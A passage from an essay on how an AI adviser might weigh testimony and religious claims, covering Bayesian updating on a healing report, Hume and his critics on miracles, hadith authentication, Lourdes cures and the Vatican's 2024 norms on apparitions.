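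Frederick Schauer has defended exclusionary rules even for judges, arguing that judges, like jurors, misjudge evidence and may overrate their own ability to handle it. A person or an AI that decides case by case might make more mistakes than one that follows a crude rule. Suppose an AI's developers find that it consistently overrates vivid first-person accounts. Telling it to ignore such accounts would sometimes throw away good evidence, but might still reduce its errors overall. Schauer's critics reply that nobody has much data on whether exclusionary rules make courts more accurate. Developers can test a rule more easily, by asking a model thousands of questions with known answers, with the rule and without it. If giving vivid accounts less weight works better than ignoring them, the developers should do that instead.

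Incentives may be a stronger reason to exclude some claims. If people learned that an AI becomes more helpful whenever a user claims a revelation, some of them would start claiming revelations. The AI should partly respond by giving such claims less weight, because they are easy to fake. But an AI that answers hundreds of millions of people is also setting a policy, so it might reasonably refuse to act on certain kinds of claim even when a particular user is probably sincere.

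Reasons of this sort mostly concern what the AI says or helps with. Suppose a man asks whether his neighbour, who has a conviction for theft, took his bicycle. The conviction presumably makes it somewhat more likely, and the AI has no reason to believe otherwise, but it does have reason not to write an accusation on that basis. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted courts to admit almost all evidence, with exceptions for delay, expense and vexation. An AI can likewise stop looking for further evidence when the question doesn't justify the effort. But when it needs an estimate, as it does for the woman's tumour, it shouldn't adopt a rule that excludes relevant evidence just because courts have similar rules.

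### The healing case with numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them.

Take the claim that the woman's tumour would not have shrunk without the prayer. (This sets aside the friend's other possible view, that God works through ordinary remission.) An AI knows about the prayer and the scans, and gives the claim a probability of 1%. Then the woman mentions the warmth. The AI believes that she felt it, and thinks there is a 30% chance that a feeling like that is a reliable sign of healing.

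- If the feeling is a reliable sign, 90% of people whom prayer heals have it, and so do 4.5% of people whom prayer doesn't heal. The ratio is 20.
- If the feeling is an unreliable sign, half of the people who pray at the shrine have it, whatever the reason their tumours shrank. The ratio is 1.

Someone sure that the feeling is reliable would go from 1% to about 17%, while someone sure that it is unreliable would stay at 1%. The AI gives these camps 30% and 70%. Averaging their conclusions in those proportions yields 5.7%, which is more than three times too high.

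To get the right answer, the AI has to work out the overall probability of the warmth both with and without healing by prayer. If prayer healed her, the probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.62. If it didn't, the probability is 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.3635. The ratio of the two is about 1.7, which raises the probability that prayer healed her from 1% to about 1.7%. On the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale for such ratios, 20 counts as "strong" evidence and anything below 3.2 is "barely worth mentioning".

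The average is wrong because the woman's feeling of warmth is also evidence about whether that feeling is a reliable sign. She probably wasn't healed by prayer, so if the feeling were reliable, she would have had only about a 5.4% chance of having it, compared with 50% if it were unreliable. Since she did have it, the AI should lower its probability that the feeling is reliable from 30% to about 4.4%. If it then averages the two camps' conclusions with weights of 4.4% and 95.6%, it gets 1.7% again.

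People reason like this all the time. If a thermometer shows 43°C for a child happily running around the garden, most parents start to doubt the thermometer, though the child's temperature may still be a little higher than they thought.

Averaging is fine as long as the weights take account of the evidence. Avitabile and Cevolani use a correct average for a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose the lights go out as Ann reads her test, and she is only 80% sure that it was positive. Her chance of having COVID-19 is 27% if the test was positive and about 2% if it was negative. She can average these, with weights of 80% and 20%, to get 22%. This method is called *Jeffrey conditioning*, and it works because the 80% is her confidence after she has looked at the test.

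The AI's result depends heavily on some of the made-up numbers, as the table shows. Each row after the first changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Chance that prayer healed her | Chance that the feeling is a reliable sign |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| If the feeling is unreliable, only 5% of pilgrims have it | 6.0% | 31% |
| The chance that the feeling is reliable starts at 60% | 3.2% | 14% |
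| The chance that prayer healed her starts at 90% | 94% | 41% |

In the second row, the woman would have been about equally likely to feel warmth whether or not the feeling was reliable, so her experience hardly changes how credible the feeling is, and the simple average would have been nearly right. This suggests it would be useful for the AI to find out how many pilgrims feel warmth when they pray. The friend and the oncologist disagree about what the warmth means, but they could both accept that count.

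The last row might describe the friend, who began with the same 30% confidence in the feeling as the AI but was already almost sure that prayer had healed the woman. To him, the warmth is what a reliable sign would have produced, so his trust rises to 41% while the AI's falls to 4.4%. Now suppose a second pilgrim reports the same warmth before her own recovery. Her report has a ratio of about 2.1 for the friend and about 1.08 for the AI. They trusted the source equally at the start and neither has made a mistake, yet the AI is now close to treating it as inadmissible. Some disputes over what counts as evidence could begin this way, as disagreements about particular claims that later spread to the sources.

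Doctors face the same choice between excluding a suspect source and discounting it. Pharmaceutical companies pay for many of the trials that the oncologist relies on. Lorenzo Casini and Jürgen Landes, in another chapter of the volume that Piazza and colleagues edited, cite research in which trials with a conflict of interest were four times as likely to report positive outcomes. Bias may not explain all of the difference, because companies can afford larger and better-designed trials. Casini and Landes argue that researchers should keep these trials and account for what they know about the funding, rather than discard them or mark them all down by a fixed amount. Their model, like the healing example, consists of a claim, a report, and the reliability of whoever produced the report. An AI that reasons this way about both pilgrims and drug companies is therefore not holding religion to a special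 standard.

### When shared evidence brings people together

The friend and the oncologist might come to agree if they kept watching the same pilgrims for long enough. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* describes a theorem, published by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, about two people who start with different probabilities and see the same endless stream of data. If they agree at the start about which outcomes have a probability of zero, their forecasts of everything still to come will grow arbitrarily close.

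The condition is easy to break. Suppose the friend is completely certain that, in the long run, at least half of all pilgrims will recover, while the oncologist thinks that fewer might. If the true figure is a tenth, the friend has assigned zero probability to what he will see, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the two will come to agree. Someone who is 99.9% certain of a claim can eventually agree with someone who is 1% certain of it, but only if neither has ruled out what actually happens.

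Even when the condition holds, the theorem is only about forecasts of what people will observe. The friend and the oncologist could come to agree exactly on how many of next year's pilgrims will recover and still disagree about why. To agree about a hidden cause, they also need to know how to interpret what they observe. The statistician Leonard Savage had earlier shown that if both know how often each kind of observation occurs when the claim is true and when it is false, and those frequencies differ, both will learn the truth and so agree.

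Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, asked what happens if people are very slightly unsure about those frequencies. Suppose doctors at the shrine mark each recovery as "explained" or "unexplained" in a register that never ends. The friend starts out two-thirds confident that prayer heals people there, and the oncologist one-third.

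- The friend expects doctors to mark about 75% of recoveries as unexplained if prayer heals people, and about 25% if it doesn't.
- The oncologist expects about 80% and 20%.
- Each allows a tiny chance that the register works in some quite different way, in which case any percentage is as likely as any other, whether or not prayer heals.

Suppose the figure settles at 75%. The friend expected this and becomes almost certain that prayer heals. The oncologist had considered 75% nearly impossible whether or not prayer heals, and can explain it only by the small remaining chance that the register works differently. In that case the register is no evidence about prayer, so the oncologist goes back to one-third. If the figure had settled at 50%, both would have gone back to where they started. With these starting points and doubts this small, they end up at least about a third apart whatever the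 register shows. Beforehand, each was almost sure that they would learn the truth and the other would not.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that each of two people gives a positive, finite probability density to every possible frequency of signals, both if the claim is true and if it is false. Even an endless record then supplies only a finite likelihood ratio, so the prior odds still affect each person's conclusion, and the two never agree completely except by coincidence. Their main theorem makes the stronger claim that however close the two are to knowing how to read the signals, some form of remaining doubt will still leave them substantially apart.

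That isn't true of every form of doubt. The oncologist's conclusion in the example is a little odd, because 75% is much closer to 80% than to 20%. The oncologist ignores this only because the leftover doubt is spread evenly. If the doubt follows a bell curve around 80% and 20%, the register counts overwhelmingly in favour of prayer, and the disagreement vanishes as the doubt shrinks. If it has "fat tails" (surprising frequencies become less likely only gradually), some disagreement always remains, though it can be slight. With one common fat-tailed distribution, a power law with exponent 2, a figure of 75% would have a ratio of 121 for the oncologist, who would end at about 98%.

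Fat tails are natural when people doubt their whole account of where the evidence comes from, as sensible people sometimes should. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for traces of a secret nuclear weapons programme. Finding residue at three sites would nearly prove that the programme exists, but finding it in every building in the country would make the inspectors suspect their instruments. People would likewise doubt a shrine's certifications if it certified every visitor as healed.

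Nobody has an endless register, and disagreement is less of a problem over shorter periods. When people are nearly certain how to read the signals, their views come close together and stay close for a long time before they separate. But in one of the paper's examples, where each person's uncertainty is about one part in a thousand, the expected disagreement starts to grow quickly after only around 30 observations.

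An hour spent asking the doctors who fill in the register how they decide that a recovery is "unexplained" may therefore be more useful to an adviser than another thousand entries. If the friend and the oncologist knew how the doctors decide, they would have less room to read the same entries differently. This would help only with their disagreement about the register, and they may also disagree about God.

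### Invented numbers, contested priors and faith

An obvious objection to the healing example is that its numbers are made up, and made-up probabilities have done harm. In 1964 a Los Angeles prosecutor asked a mathematician to multiply together several assumed probabilities, such as a one in four chance that a man has a moustache. The result was a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would fit the description of two robbers. The jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins, who fit it. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968 because the features weren't independent and the figures had no reliable basis.

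Defenders of probability in law reply that people can use measured frequencies where they exist and ranges where they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes both suggestions. The oncologist can cite remission rates, but has to choose among the rates for all tumours, for this type, and for patients of the woman's age, which may differ a lot. Ranges help when the conclusion stays the same across them. In the first three rows of the table, the answer runs from 1.7% to 6.0%, and no sensible advice about her scans would depend on where in that range it falls. If the advice did change within the range, the AI would learn that it doesn't know enough to advise her confidently.

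If the AI told her "1.7%", she would have no way of knowing that the decimal place came from a guess. It would be more honest to say that the warmth adds a little support, and that it would add more if very few pilgrims felt anything like it.

A more serious complaint is that the dispute returns in the choice of prior. The friend starts at 90% and ends at 94%, while the oncologist could start at 1% and end at 1.7%, and both updates are consistent with Bayes' rule. Starting at 50% would not make the AI neutral, because it would be assuming, before it heard about the warmth, that prayer is as likely to explain her remission as all other explanations combined.

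Much of this is true. The rule shows how to update a belief but not what belief to start with. It does let the AI separate how much the experience should change the woman's confidence from how confident she should have been beforehand, which people tend to argue about together. The friend and the oncologist can both accept a ratio of 1.7, so the AI can tell her that the experience should make her slightly more confident than she was, without saying how confident she should be. But the 1.7 depends on the 30% chance that the feeling is reliable. At 100% the ratio would be 20, and at 0% it would be 1. A principle such as "trust what you feel in prayer" has therefore also become a prior, about a source rather than a tumour, and people with different epistemic principles will still disagree about it.

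Expressing trust in a source as a prior lets people revise it. Someone who doubts a source can learn that it did well on other questions, or that it contradicts itself, and trust it more or less as a result. They can't do this if they exclude the source absolutely or assign a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

Some believers will say that this misunderstands faith altogether. Søren Kierkegaard argued in *Concluding Unscientific Postscript* (1846) that historical inquiry yields only approximations, and that no approximation, however good, can be the basis of faith. His argument has some force outside religion too. A man who recalculates the probability that his wife is faithful every time she comes home late doesn't trust her more than other husbands trust their wives, even if his answer is always 99%.

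An AI would therefore be wrong to treat "I have faith" as a very high probability and then point out that the evidence doesn't support it, because the person may have been describing a commitment and not an estimate. But people of faith also hold ordinary beliefs about what will happen, and some of these have consequences they would care about. The AI has no probability to correct if the woman says that God will be with her whatever the next scan shows, but the remission rates are relevant if she predicts that the scan will be clear.

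## Reports of miracles and revelation as testimony

The woman at the shrine has two scans, so nobody doubts that her tumour shrank. Most miracle claims rest only on a story that someone told and others passed on. Anyone who hears such a story has to decide whether the event happened at all before arguing about what caused it. An AI is in that position about almost everything, since nearly all it knows comes from things people wrote.

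### Two theories of testimony

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* asks whether testimony is a basic source of justification or can be reduced to others, such as perception, memory and inference. David Hume held the second view, now called *reductionism*, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). In his view, we believe witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts, and without that experience we would have no reason to believe them.

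Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume's, thought that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that a listener may rely on the second inclination without first defending it. On his view, a report deserves belief unless the listener has a *defeater*, which is information that removes or weakens its support, such as the news that the speaker was drunk. (Nyāya philosophers had taken much the same line against the Buddhists.)

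C. A. J. Coady sided with Reid in *Testimony* (1992), and one of his main objections to Hume is that the appeal to what "we" have observed fails on either reading of "we". If it means everybody, the argument is circular, because each of us knows about nearly all of those observations through testimony. If it means one person, there are far too few observations, since most people have never checked, for example, any claim about Antarctica firsthand.

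A language model is less able than people are to check testimony against its own observations. It can run a program to check a sum, and many models can look at a photograph, but it has never heard a witness describe something and then gone to see whether the description was true. On a strict reading of Hume's theory, it should believe hardly anything. It can compare reports with other reports and find, for example, that old railway timetables fit the dates in travellers' diaries. This is useful, but Hume had in mind support that doesn't itself depend on testimony.

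An AI that trusted testimony by default, as Reid's theory allows, would believe too much. Its training text includes novels, advertisements and forgeries along with honest reports, and the honest reports conflict. The Gospels report that Jesus died on the cross, and most Muslims read the Quran as denying it. If the AI trusts both by default, each gives it a reason to doubt the other, so the default doesn't help it decide between them.

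Under either theory, an AI should in practice put more trust in the kinds of text that have proved accurate when somebody could check them. The theories differ most over testimony from strangers. When a user writes that her mother got over pneumonia last week, a follower of Reid believes her without needing a further reason, while a follower of Hume believes her because people rarely make such things up. Hume's argument about miracles challenges both theories, because a follower of Reid can treat an event's improbability alone as a reason not to believe a report of it.

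### Hume's argument

Hume was attacking a particular defence of religion. Falkenstein, in *Hume on Miracles*, traces it to John Locke. Eyewitnesses assure us that a miracle occurred, the miracle is a sign that the message delivered with it comes from God, and a message from God deserves faith. Hume went after the first step, in a chapter called "Of Miracles". Its first half runs roughly like this:

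1. A sensible person is as confident as the evidence warrants, and on matters of fact the evidence comes from experience.
2. Experience is also our only reason for trusting witnesses.
3. When a witness reports something very unusual, our experience of witnesses pulls one way and our experience of the world pulls the other.
4. A miracle violates a law of nature. We call something a law only if experience has supported it without exception, so the case against a miracle is as strong as a case from experience can be.
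5. Testimony can therefore establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be even more miraculous. Even then, we should subtract the weaker side from the stronger and believe only as firmly as the remainder allows.

This test does not rule out believing in a miracle, but the second half of the chapter argues that no actual testimony has come close to passing it. Hume says that no miracle has had enough educated, honest witnesses with reputations to lose, that people enjoy marvels, and that religious people may lie for a good cause. He adds that such stories flourish mostly among "ignorant and barbarous nations", which is prejudice and fits badly with his own examples. He describes cures at the tomb of a deacon in Paris during his own lifetime. Respectable witnesses confirmed them before honest judges, and the Jesuits, who badly wanted to discredit the cures, could never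 clearly refute them. Hume rejects them anyway because such events are impossible. If that is reason enough, his complaints about ignorant witnesses add little to his argument.

His fourth reason is that each religion's miracles are evidence against the miracles of every other religion, because each religion offers miracles as proof of its own system and the systems contradict one another. He compares this to a trial in which two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two others say he was two hundred leagues away at the time.

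The philosopher of science John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), replies that a court could still decide such a case, because one pair of witnesses may be much more credible than the other. He also points out that the argument works only if each miracle would *prove* its religion, whereas the more careful Christian writers of the time claimed only that miracles lend it some support. Suppose someone considers two rival religions equally likely. If the first has a report that is ten times as probable if that religion is true as if its rival is, and the rival's best report favours the rival by a factor of two, the odds are five to one for the first. The reports would cancel exactly only if they were equally strong. The events themselves don't conflict, since one man could recover at a temple in Siam and another at a church in Rome, and many believers readily accept that both did.

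Hume's point still has some force against a careless adviser. An AI that believed reports of healings at one religion's shrines but dismissed equally good reports from another's would need a reason other than the first religion's popularity in its training text.

Hume set limits to his conclusion. If writers in every language agreed that the whole earth was dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers brought home the same story from everywhere, he would believe it and look for the cause. But if every historian of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, been buried for a month and then returned to govern for three years, he would conclude that she had faked her death.

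It is hard to find a difference between the two cases except that he could imagine a natural cause for the darkness. Step 4 also seems suspicious. To know that experience has been uniform against people coming back from the dead, you must already have dismissed every report that somebody did.

An AI has a particular reason to be wary of Hume's argument against believing reports of miracles. Hume mentions an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", because he had only known warm weather and needed very strong testimony to accept anything so unfamiliar, but the prince was still wrong. A language model is in much the same position when a user tells it about a surprising event from the year after its training text ends.

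### What probability adds

The first good mathematical reply came from Richard Price, the minister who had Thomas Bayes's work on probability published after Bayes's death. Price denied that even a long, uniform run of past cases proves what will happen in the next one. He also denied that an event's improbability by itself weakens a witness's testimony. For example, we believe a usually accurate newspaper when it prints the winning number in a lottery, though the odds against that number were enormous.

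Earman shows that Price was right about lotteries but not in general. Suppose an urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and a witness who sees colours correctly 90% of the time reports that someone drew the white ball. The chance that she is right is only 1 in 112, because nearly all the draws are black and a tenth of those look white to her. If the 1,000 balls had numbers instead, and her mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong numbers, her report of any particular number would have a 90% chance of being right, because she would rarely name that number by mistake.

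So the question about a miracle report is whether mistakes would tend to produce it. Earman thinks this varies from case to case. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, whose essay on probability Earman reprints, considered a witness with a strong interest in announcing one particular number, and found that this interest greatly weakens the testimony. That seems the closer comparison for many religious reports, because people who misremember a pilgrimage, for example, probably don't make random errors.

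In 1838, Charles Babbage tried to rebut Hume while accepting his standard that the falsehood of the testimony must be less probable than the miracle. From human history so far, he estimated the odds against a dead man's return at about 200 billion to 1. If six witnesses who don't know each other are each right 99 times in 100, the chance that all six are wrong together is one in a trillion, which is five times less likely than the miracle. Babbage admitted that comparing these two numbers isn't a full calculation. A full calculation using likelihood ratios, and assuming that each witness answers a yes-or-no question, gives the dead man's return a probability of about 82%.

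### Six witnesses and one mistake

Suppose the odds of some event are one to a trillion before anyone speaks. Six people then report it. Each would certainly have reported the event if it happened, and had a 1 in 100 chance of reporting it if it didn't, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 100. If the witnesses are independent, we can multiply the six ratios to get a trillion, which makes the odds even.

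Earman notes that the witnesses needn't be reliable in the ordinary sense. Someone who reports a miracle 90% of the time when there is one, and 60% when there isn't, is a poor witness, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. But 69 such witnesses, if they are independent, would also bring the odds past even.

This calculation depends on the reports being independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all six go back to one mistaken source, such as a rumour the witnesses all heard or a trick they all watched, which would have led them all to report the event whether or not it happened. Then the probability of getting all six reports without the event is at least 1 in 1,000, so the combined ratio is at most 1,000.

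| Witnesses | Combined ratio if they are certainly independent | Combined ratio with a 1 in 1,000 chance of one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 91 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 909 |
| 3 | 1 million | 999 |
| 6 | 1 trillion | Just under 1,000 |

The odds rise from one in a trillion to one in a billion, and stay there. The fourth witness adds almost nothing, and neither would the four-millionth. It would be more useful to find out whether the first three had talked to each other. (Someone who began with odds of 1 to 1,000, perhaps because they already believed in a God who does such things, would get to even with the same reports.)

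Doubts about the testimony seem to best explain why sensible people disbelieve some very popular stories. Earman doesn't believe that aliens abduct people, although a great many Americans report it. He refuses to set the probability at zero, since other planets may well have life. He doesn't think an extremely low starting probability justifies his disbelief either, because he would stay unconvinced even if hundreds of millions of people reported abductions. He doubts that the reports are independent, because people who describe similar captors have watched similar television programmes. Physical evidence, such as a piece of the flying saucer, would change his mind. He also doubts that people caught up in collective excitement, at a faith-healing meeting for instance, are any more likely to report a wonder when one occurs than when none does.

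It is easy to miss that written reports depend on one another. A thousand web pages about a weeping statue may all come from one newspaper story, and a model could easily mistake them for independent reports. Similarly, most New Testament scholars think that Matthew and Luke both drew on Mark, so a healing that appears in all three Gospels may rest on one report.

Hume was therefore wrong if he meant that no testimony could ever be good enough. His supporters doubt that he meant anything so simple. *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (Millican, 2013) grants that the essay has flaws but argues that Earman misinterprets it. *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* (Vanderburgh, 2005) argues that Hume was weighing evidence as lawyers do, in a way that was never supposed to fit the mathematics of probability. Either way, the stronger objection to most actual miracle reports is that accepting them would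 require ruling out a shared mistake with extraordinary confidence, a point Hume hardly developed.

### Revelation as a chain

A scripture reaches a reader today through four stages: God or another divine speaker communicated something, a recipient understood it, other people passed it on, and someone wrote it down and copied it. If each stage has a 90% chance of having gone right, independently of the others, the chance that all four did is about 66%.

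Locke had the same worry but did not put numbers on it. *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) separates *original* revelation, which God makes directly to someone's mind, from *traditional* revelation, which reaches everybody else through words. Noah saw the flood, but Locke's readers had only a book about it, and they were less sure that Moses wrote the book than if they had seen him write it.

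One of Locke's contemporaries, John Craig, went further and tried to calculate how fast the evidence for Christianity was fading. He assumed that the world would end when the religion stopped being probable, and calculated that this would happen 1,454 years after he wrote. Laplace thought the analysis faulty and the assumption bizarre, but he agreed that a report loses force as it passes along a chain, until the claim is no more probable than if nobody had reported it. Even Hume defended Christianity against this argument. He pointed out that most of the links in the chain are copyists and printers, who do much the same job with much the same fidelity. Parallel copies also help, because people can find a scribe's mistake by comparing his manuscript with another that doesn't descend from it.

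That leaves the first link, for which Locke's rule is "whether it be a divine revelation or no, reason must judge". He accepts that whatever God reveals is certainly true, and that a clear revelation should overrule a merely probable conclusion of our own. But we can never be more certain that God said something than we are of the grounds for thinking so. A supposed revelation that one body was in two places at once would have to be a mistake, because we are surer that this is impossible than we could be that the message came from God. Nor can we treat a book's divine origin as a matter of faith, unless God has also revealed that the book came from him.

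Many theologians reject the rule. John Calvin had argued more than a century earlier that scripture authenticates itself, and that believers recognise it as God's word through the inner witness of the Holy Spirit, without weighing arguments. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), the philosopher Alvin Plantinga develops this into a theory of knowledge. He argues that if God made people so that the Spirit produces true beliefs in them when they read the Gospel, those beliefs can be knowledge even though the believer has no argument for them, much as we know what we had for breakfast without inferring it. Plantinga acknowledges that this depends on whether Christianity is true, which he doesn't claim to prove.

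Plantinga's account is a reasonable explanation of how a believer could know that her faith is true, but it is much less useful to a third party. A Muslim may say the same about the Quran, and someone who shares neither experience has to decide between the two claims by other means. An AI is in this position even if Plantinga is right, because nobody supposes that the Holy Spirit testifies to language models. It therefore has to use Locke's rule when it forms its own estimate, but it shouldn't tell a believer that she must have reached her faith by an argument, or that her faith fails because the argument is weak.

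### How Muslim scholars test a report

Hume dismissed the witnesses to Muhammad's miracles as "a few barbarous Arabians", although Muslim scholars had by then spent about a thousand years working out which of those witnesses to believe.

A *hadith* is a report of something Muhammad said or did. It consists of a text (*matn*) and a chain of transmitters (*isnād*), such as "A told me that B told him that C heard the Prophet say". Forgeries were common because a saying of the Prophet could settle a dispute about law or politics. Brown's *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism* (2021) describes the methods Sunni scholars developed in response, mostly between about 720 and 1000 CE.

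The critics first checked that the chain had no gaps. Each transmitter had to have lived at the right time and place to learn from the one before. The critics disagreed about how much proof this needed. On the usual account, al-Bukhari, who compiled the most respected Sunni collection, wanted evidence that the two transmitters had met, while his student Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj required only that they could have met.

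The critics then examined the transmitters. Huge biographical dictionaries recorded who was honest, who had a poor memory, and who became confused in old age. To judge a transmitter's accuracy, critics compared his versions with those of other students of the same teacher. A student who kept reporting things that none of his classmates had heard came under suspicion. The same comparison showed whether a report had parallel chains, and critics graded it partly on that basis, from sound down to forged. They reserved the category *mutawātir* for reports passed on by so many people at every stage that nobody could suppose they had all agreed on a lie. Critics were thus applying the independence condition from the witness arithmetic centuries before that arithmetic was worked out.

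Sunni hadith critics left the first link in the chain of transmission largely untested. They treated all of the Prophet's Companions as honest, so they checked whether a Companion really told the story but hardly ever whether he had made it up.

Modern historians have doubted much more than that. Ignaz Goldziher argued in 1890 that many hadiths Muslims considered authentic arose from later disputes, and Joseph Schacht extended the argument to law in 1950. Schacht thought that people often extended their chains back to the Prophet after the fact. He also noticed that the chains for a single report often all pass through one person a few generations after Muhammad, then branch out. If that person, the *common link*, invented the report, the dozens of later chains add no evidence, for the same reason that the fourth witness above added none.

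Harald Motzki explained the common link differently, as the first teacher to collect a report and pass it on systematically. He and others compare the wording of each version with its chain. If versions that share a teacher also share odd phrases, the chain is probably genuine at least that far back, since a forger would have had to fake both patterns together. In *First Century Sources for the Life of Muhammad*, Görke, Motzki and Schoeler defend this method against the historian Stephen Shoemaker, and observe that even he concedes that some of the disputed material may be authentic. That material goes back to Urwa ibn al-Zubayr, who was born a decade or so after the Prophet's death, so tracing a report to him doesn't establish that it goes back to Muhammad.

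*Hadith Criticism between Traditionists and Jurisprudents* describes how Muslim reformers in the twentieth century complained that classical scholars had judged only the chains of transmission and ignored whether a report made sense. The reformers took this as a sign that the tradition needed an overhaul. But Brown has found that many of the reports early critics faulted for their transmitters appear in later books that reject them for their contents. He concludes that the early critics often disliked what a report said and expressed this as a criticism of its chain.

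When a user asks an AI whether the Prophet said something, the AI can therefore give two good answers. One is the grade that Muslim scholars gave the report, which anyone can look up. The other is an estimate of whether he said it. A grade of "sound" is evidence that he did, but how strong depends on who is right about the common link.

### Seventy-two cures at Lourdes

The Catholic Church has tested reports of miracles at Lourdes, in France, since shortly after Bernadette Soubirous reported visions of Mary there in 1858. According to the Sanctuary of Our Lady of Lourdes' *Miraculous healings*, people have reported more than 7,000 healings, and the Church has recognised 72 as miraculous. The total was still 72 in December 2026, when InfoVaticana's *Lourdes reconoce su 72.º milagro* (2026) described the latest, the healing of Antonia Raco, an Italian woman.

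Raco had primary lateral sclerosis, a rare disease that gradually stiffens and weakens the muscles, and recovered after a pilgrimage in 2009. Pilgrims who report a cure first see doctors at the sanctuary's medical bureau. The doctors pass the few promising cases to an international committee of physicians, which asks whether the illness was serious, whether the diagnosis was secure, and whether the recovery was complete, lasting and medically unexplained. The committee couldn't agree about Raco in 2019. The Catholic Telegraph reports that new diagnostic criteria for a related disease came out the following year, which gave the committee a way to reassess her, and that a specialist examined her again in 2023. In November 2024, 17 of the 21 members judged the cure unexplained in a secret vote, Catholic News Agency (2025) reports. The vote required a two-thirds majority, and her bishop declared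 the cure a miracle only after it passed.

The committee of doctors concludes that medicine can't explain the recovery, and an atheist on the committee could accept that conclusion. The bishop decides whether God was responsible, which the doctors' vote can't settle.

This is a much stricter procedure than Hume seems to have thought any church would follow, but it has two weaknesses as evidence. The first is that the committee has never had a comparison group, because nobody runs the same procedure on people who stay at home. Millions of pilgrims visit every year, and some serious illnesses go away unexpectedly everywhere, so 72 recognised cures would be evidence for the shrine only if the same number of equally sick people elsewhere would have had fewer.

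The dates are the other problem. The sanctuary's own list shows that bishops recognised 33 of the 72 cures between 1907 and 1913, around the fiftieth anniversary of the visions, and only 10 since 1970. *The Lourdes Medical Cures Revisited* (Fee, 2012) found that the earliest records were crude or didn't exist. A sceptic will say that miracles became rarer as diagnosis improved. A defender can answer that nearly every sick pilgrim now also gets modern treatment, which makes it much harder to rule out treatment as the cause. Both explanations are probably partly right. A cure's age alone doesn't prevent recognition. In 2024 the Church recognised the 71st cure, that of an English soldier named John Traynor in 1923, after doctors interviewed by The Record had found the bureau's original verdict in the archives.

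The woman with the tumour would almost certainly not become the 73rd. She had no treatment before the second scan, which is in her favour, but her tumour shrank without disappearing, and doctors already know that some tumours do this. If her friend is a Catholic, he may be surprised that a committee serving his own Church would agree with the oncologist about whether her case can be explained. An AI could tell him this without taking a position on whether God heals people.

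### The Vatican's 2024 norms

The Church has become more cautious about visions and apparitions. In May 2024 the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican office responsible for doctrine, issued *Norms for Proceeding in the Discernment of Alleged Supernatural Phenomena* (2024). Under the old rules, a bishop could declare an apparition supernatural. Now neither he nor the Holy See will normally do so, according to Vatican News' *Vatican releases new norms on alleged supernatural phenomena* (2024). Only the Pope can authorise an exception, and AgenSIR, an Italian Catholic news agency, quotes the Dicastery as saying that popes have rarely done this in recent centuries.

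The bishop instead chooses among six conclusions, subject to the Dicastery's approval. The most favourable, *nihil obstat* ("nothing stands in the way"), lets him encourage pilgrimages and devotion without affirming that anything supernatural happened. The least favourable declares that the phenomenon is not supernatural. According to Catholic News Service's *Vatican publishes new norms to discern alleged supernatural phenomena*, Catholics have no obligation to believe in the apparition even after a favourable decision.

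The bishop looks into the honesty and mental health of the people involved, and whether anyone is making money. He also considers whether the messages agree with Catholic teaching. If a reported vision of Mary contradicted doctrine, that would count against the report, however sincere the visionary was. Hume reasoned in a similar way, but he and the bishop disagree about what is well established. Hume thought the laws of nature were so well established that a report conflicting with them is probably false.

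The six conclusions also separate belief, assertion and action, as an AI has to. A bishop can let pilgrims visit a hill without announcing, or even deciding, whether Mary appeared there.

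## Religious experience, lived experience and oral tradition as evidence

People have much more authority about what their experiences were like than about what caused them. A bishop can accept that a girl on a hillside saw a shining figure without accepting that the figure was Mary. Similarly, nobody is better placed than the woman at the shrine to describe the warmth that passed through her, but her oncologist knows more about why tumours shrink.

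### What it was like and what caused it

People can be wrong even about what an experience was like, especially when they look back on it. In a 1996 study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later judgments of the whole procedure depended mostly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long it had lasted. Still, nobody else in the room could have reported the pain better.

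People are much less reliable about causes. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked them why, none mentioned the position of the stockings.

Sometimes the person does know the cause. A man whose lips swell every time he eats prawns has good evidence that prawns are the cause, because he has seen the pattern repeat and an allergist could check it. The woman felt the warmth only once, so she has no such pattern.

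Ordinary speech runs the two questions together. "I felt God heal me" describes a feeling and also says where it came from. An AI can accept the description without doubting the woman's honesty, and treat the explanation as a claim that needs other support. (People with phantom limbs really do feel pain in a foot that they no longer have.)

A believer might answer that separating an experience from what caused it already favours the sceptic. When we look at a table, we just see the table, without first noting a table-like experience and then arguing that a table probably caused it. Some philosophers think that people can perceive God in much the same way.

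### Three defences of religious experience

Richard Swinburne's *The Existence of God* (1979) relies on what he calls the *principle of credulity*. In the wording that Holt's teaching page *Arguments for* quotes, "we ought to believe that things are as they seem to be" until we have evidence of a mistake. Swinburne adds a *principle of testimony*, which says that other people's experiences were probably as they report them. The Secular Frontier's *Swinburne's Argument from Religious Experience* (2014) shows how the two combine. If it seemed to someone that God was present, and she says so, then God probably was present, unless some special consideration counts against it. Swinburne allows four:

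- The person or the conditions are unreliable, as when she had taken a hallucinogen.
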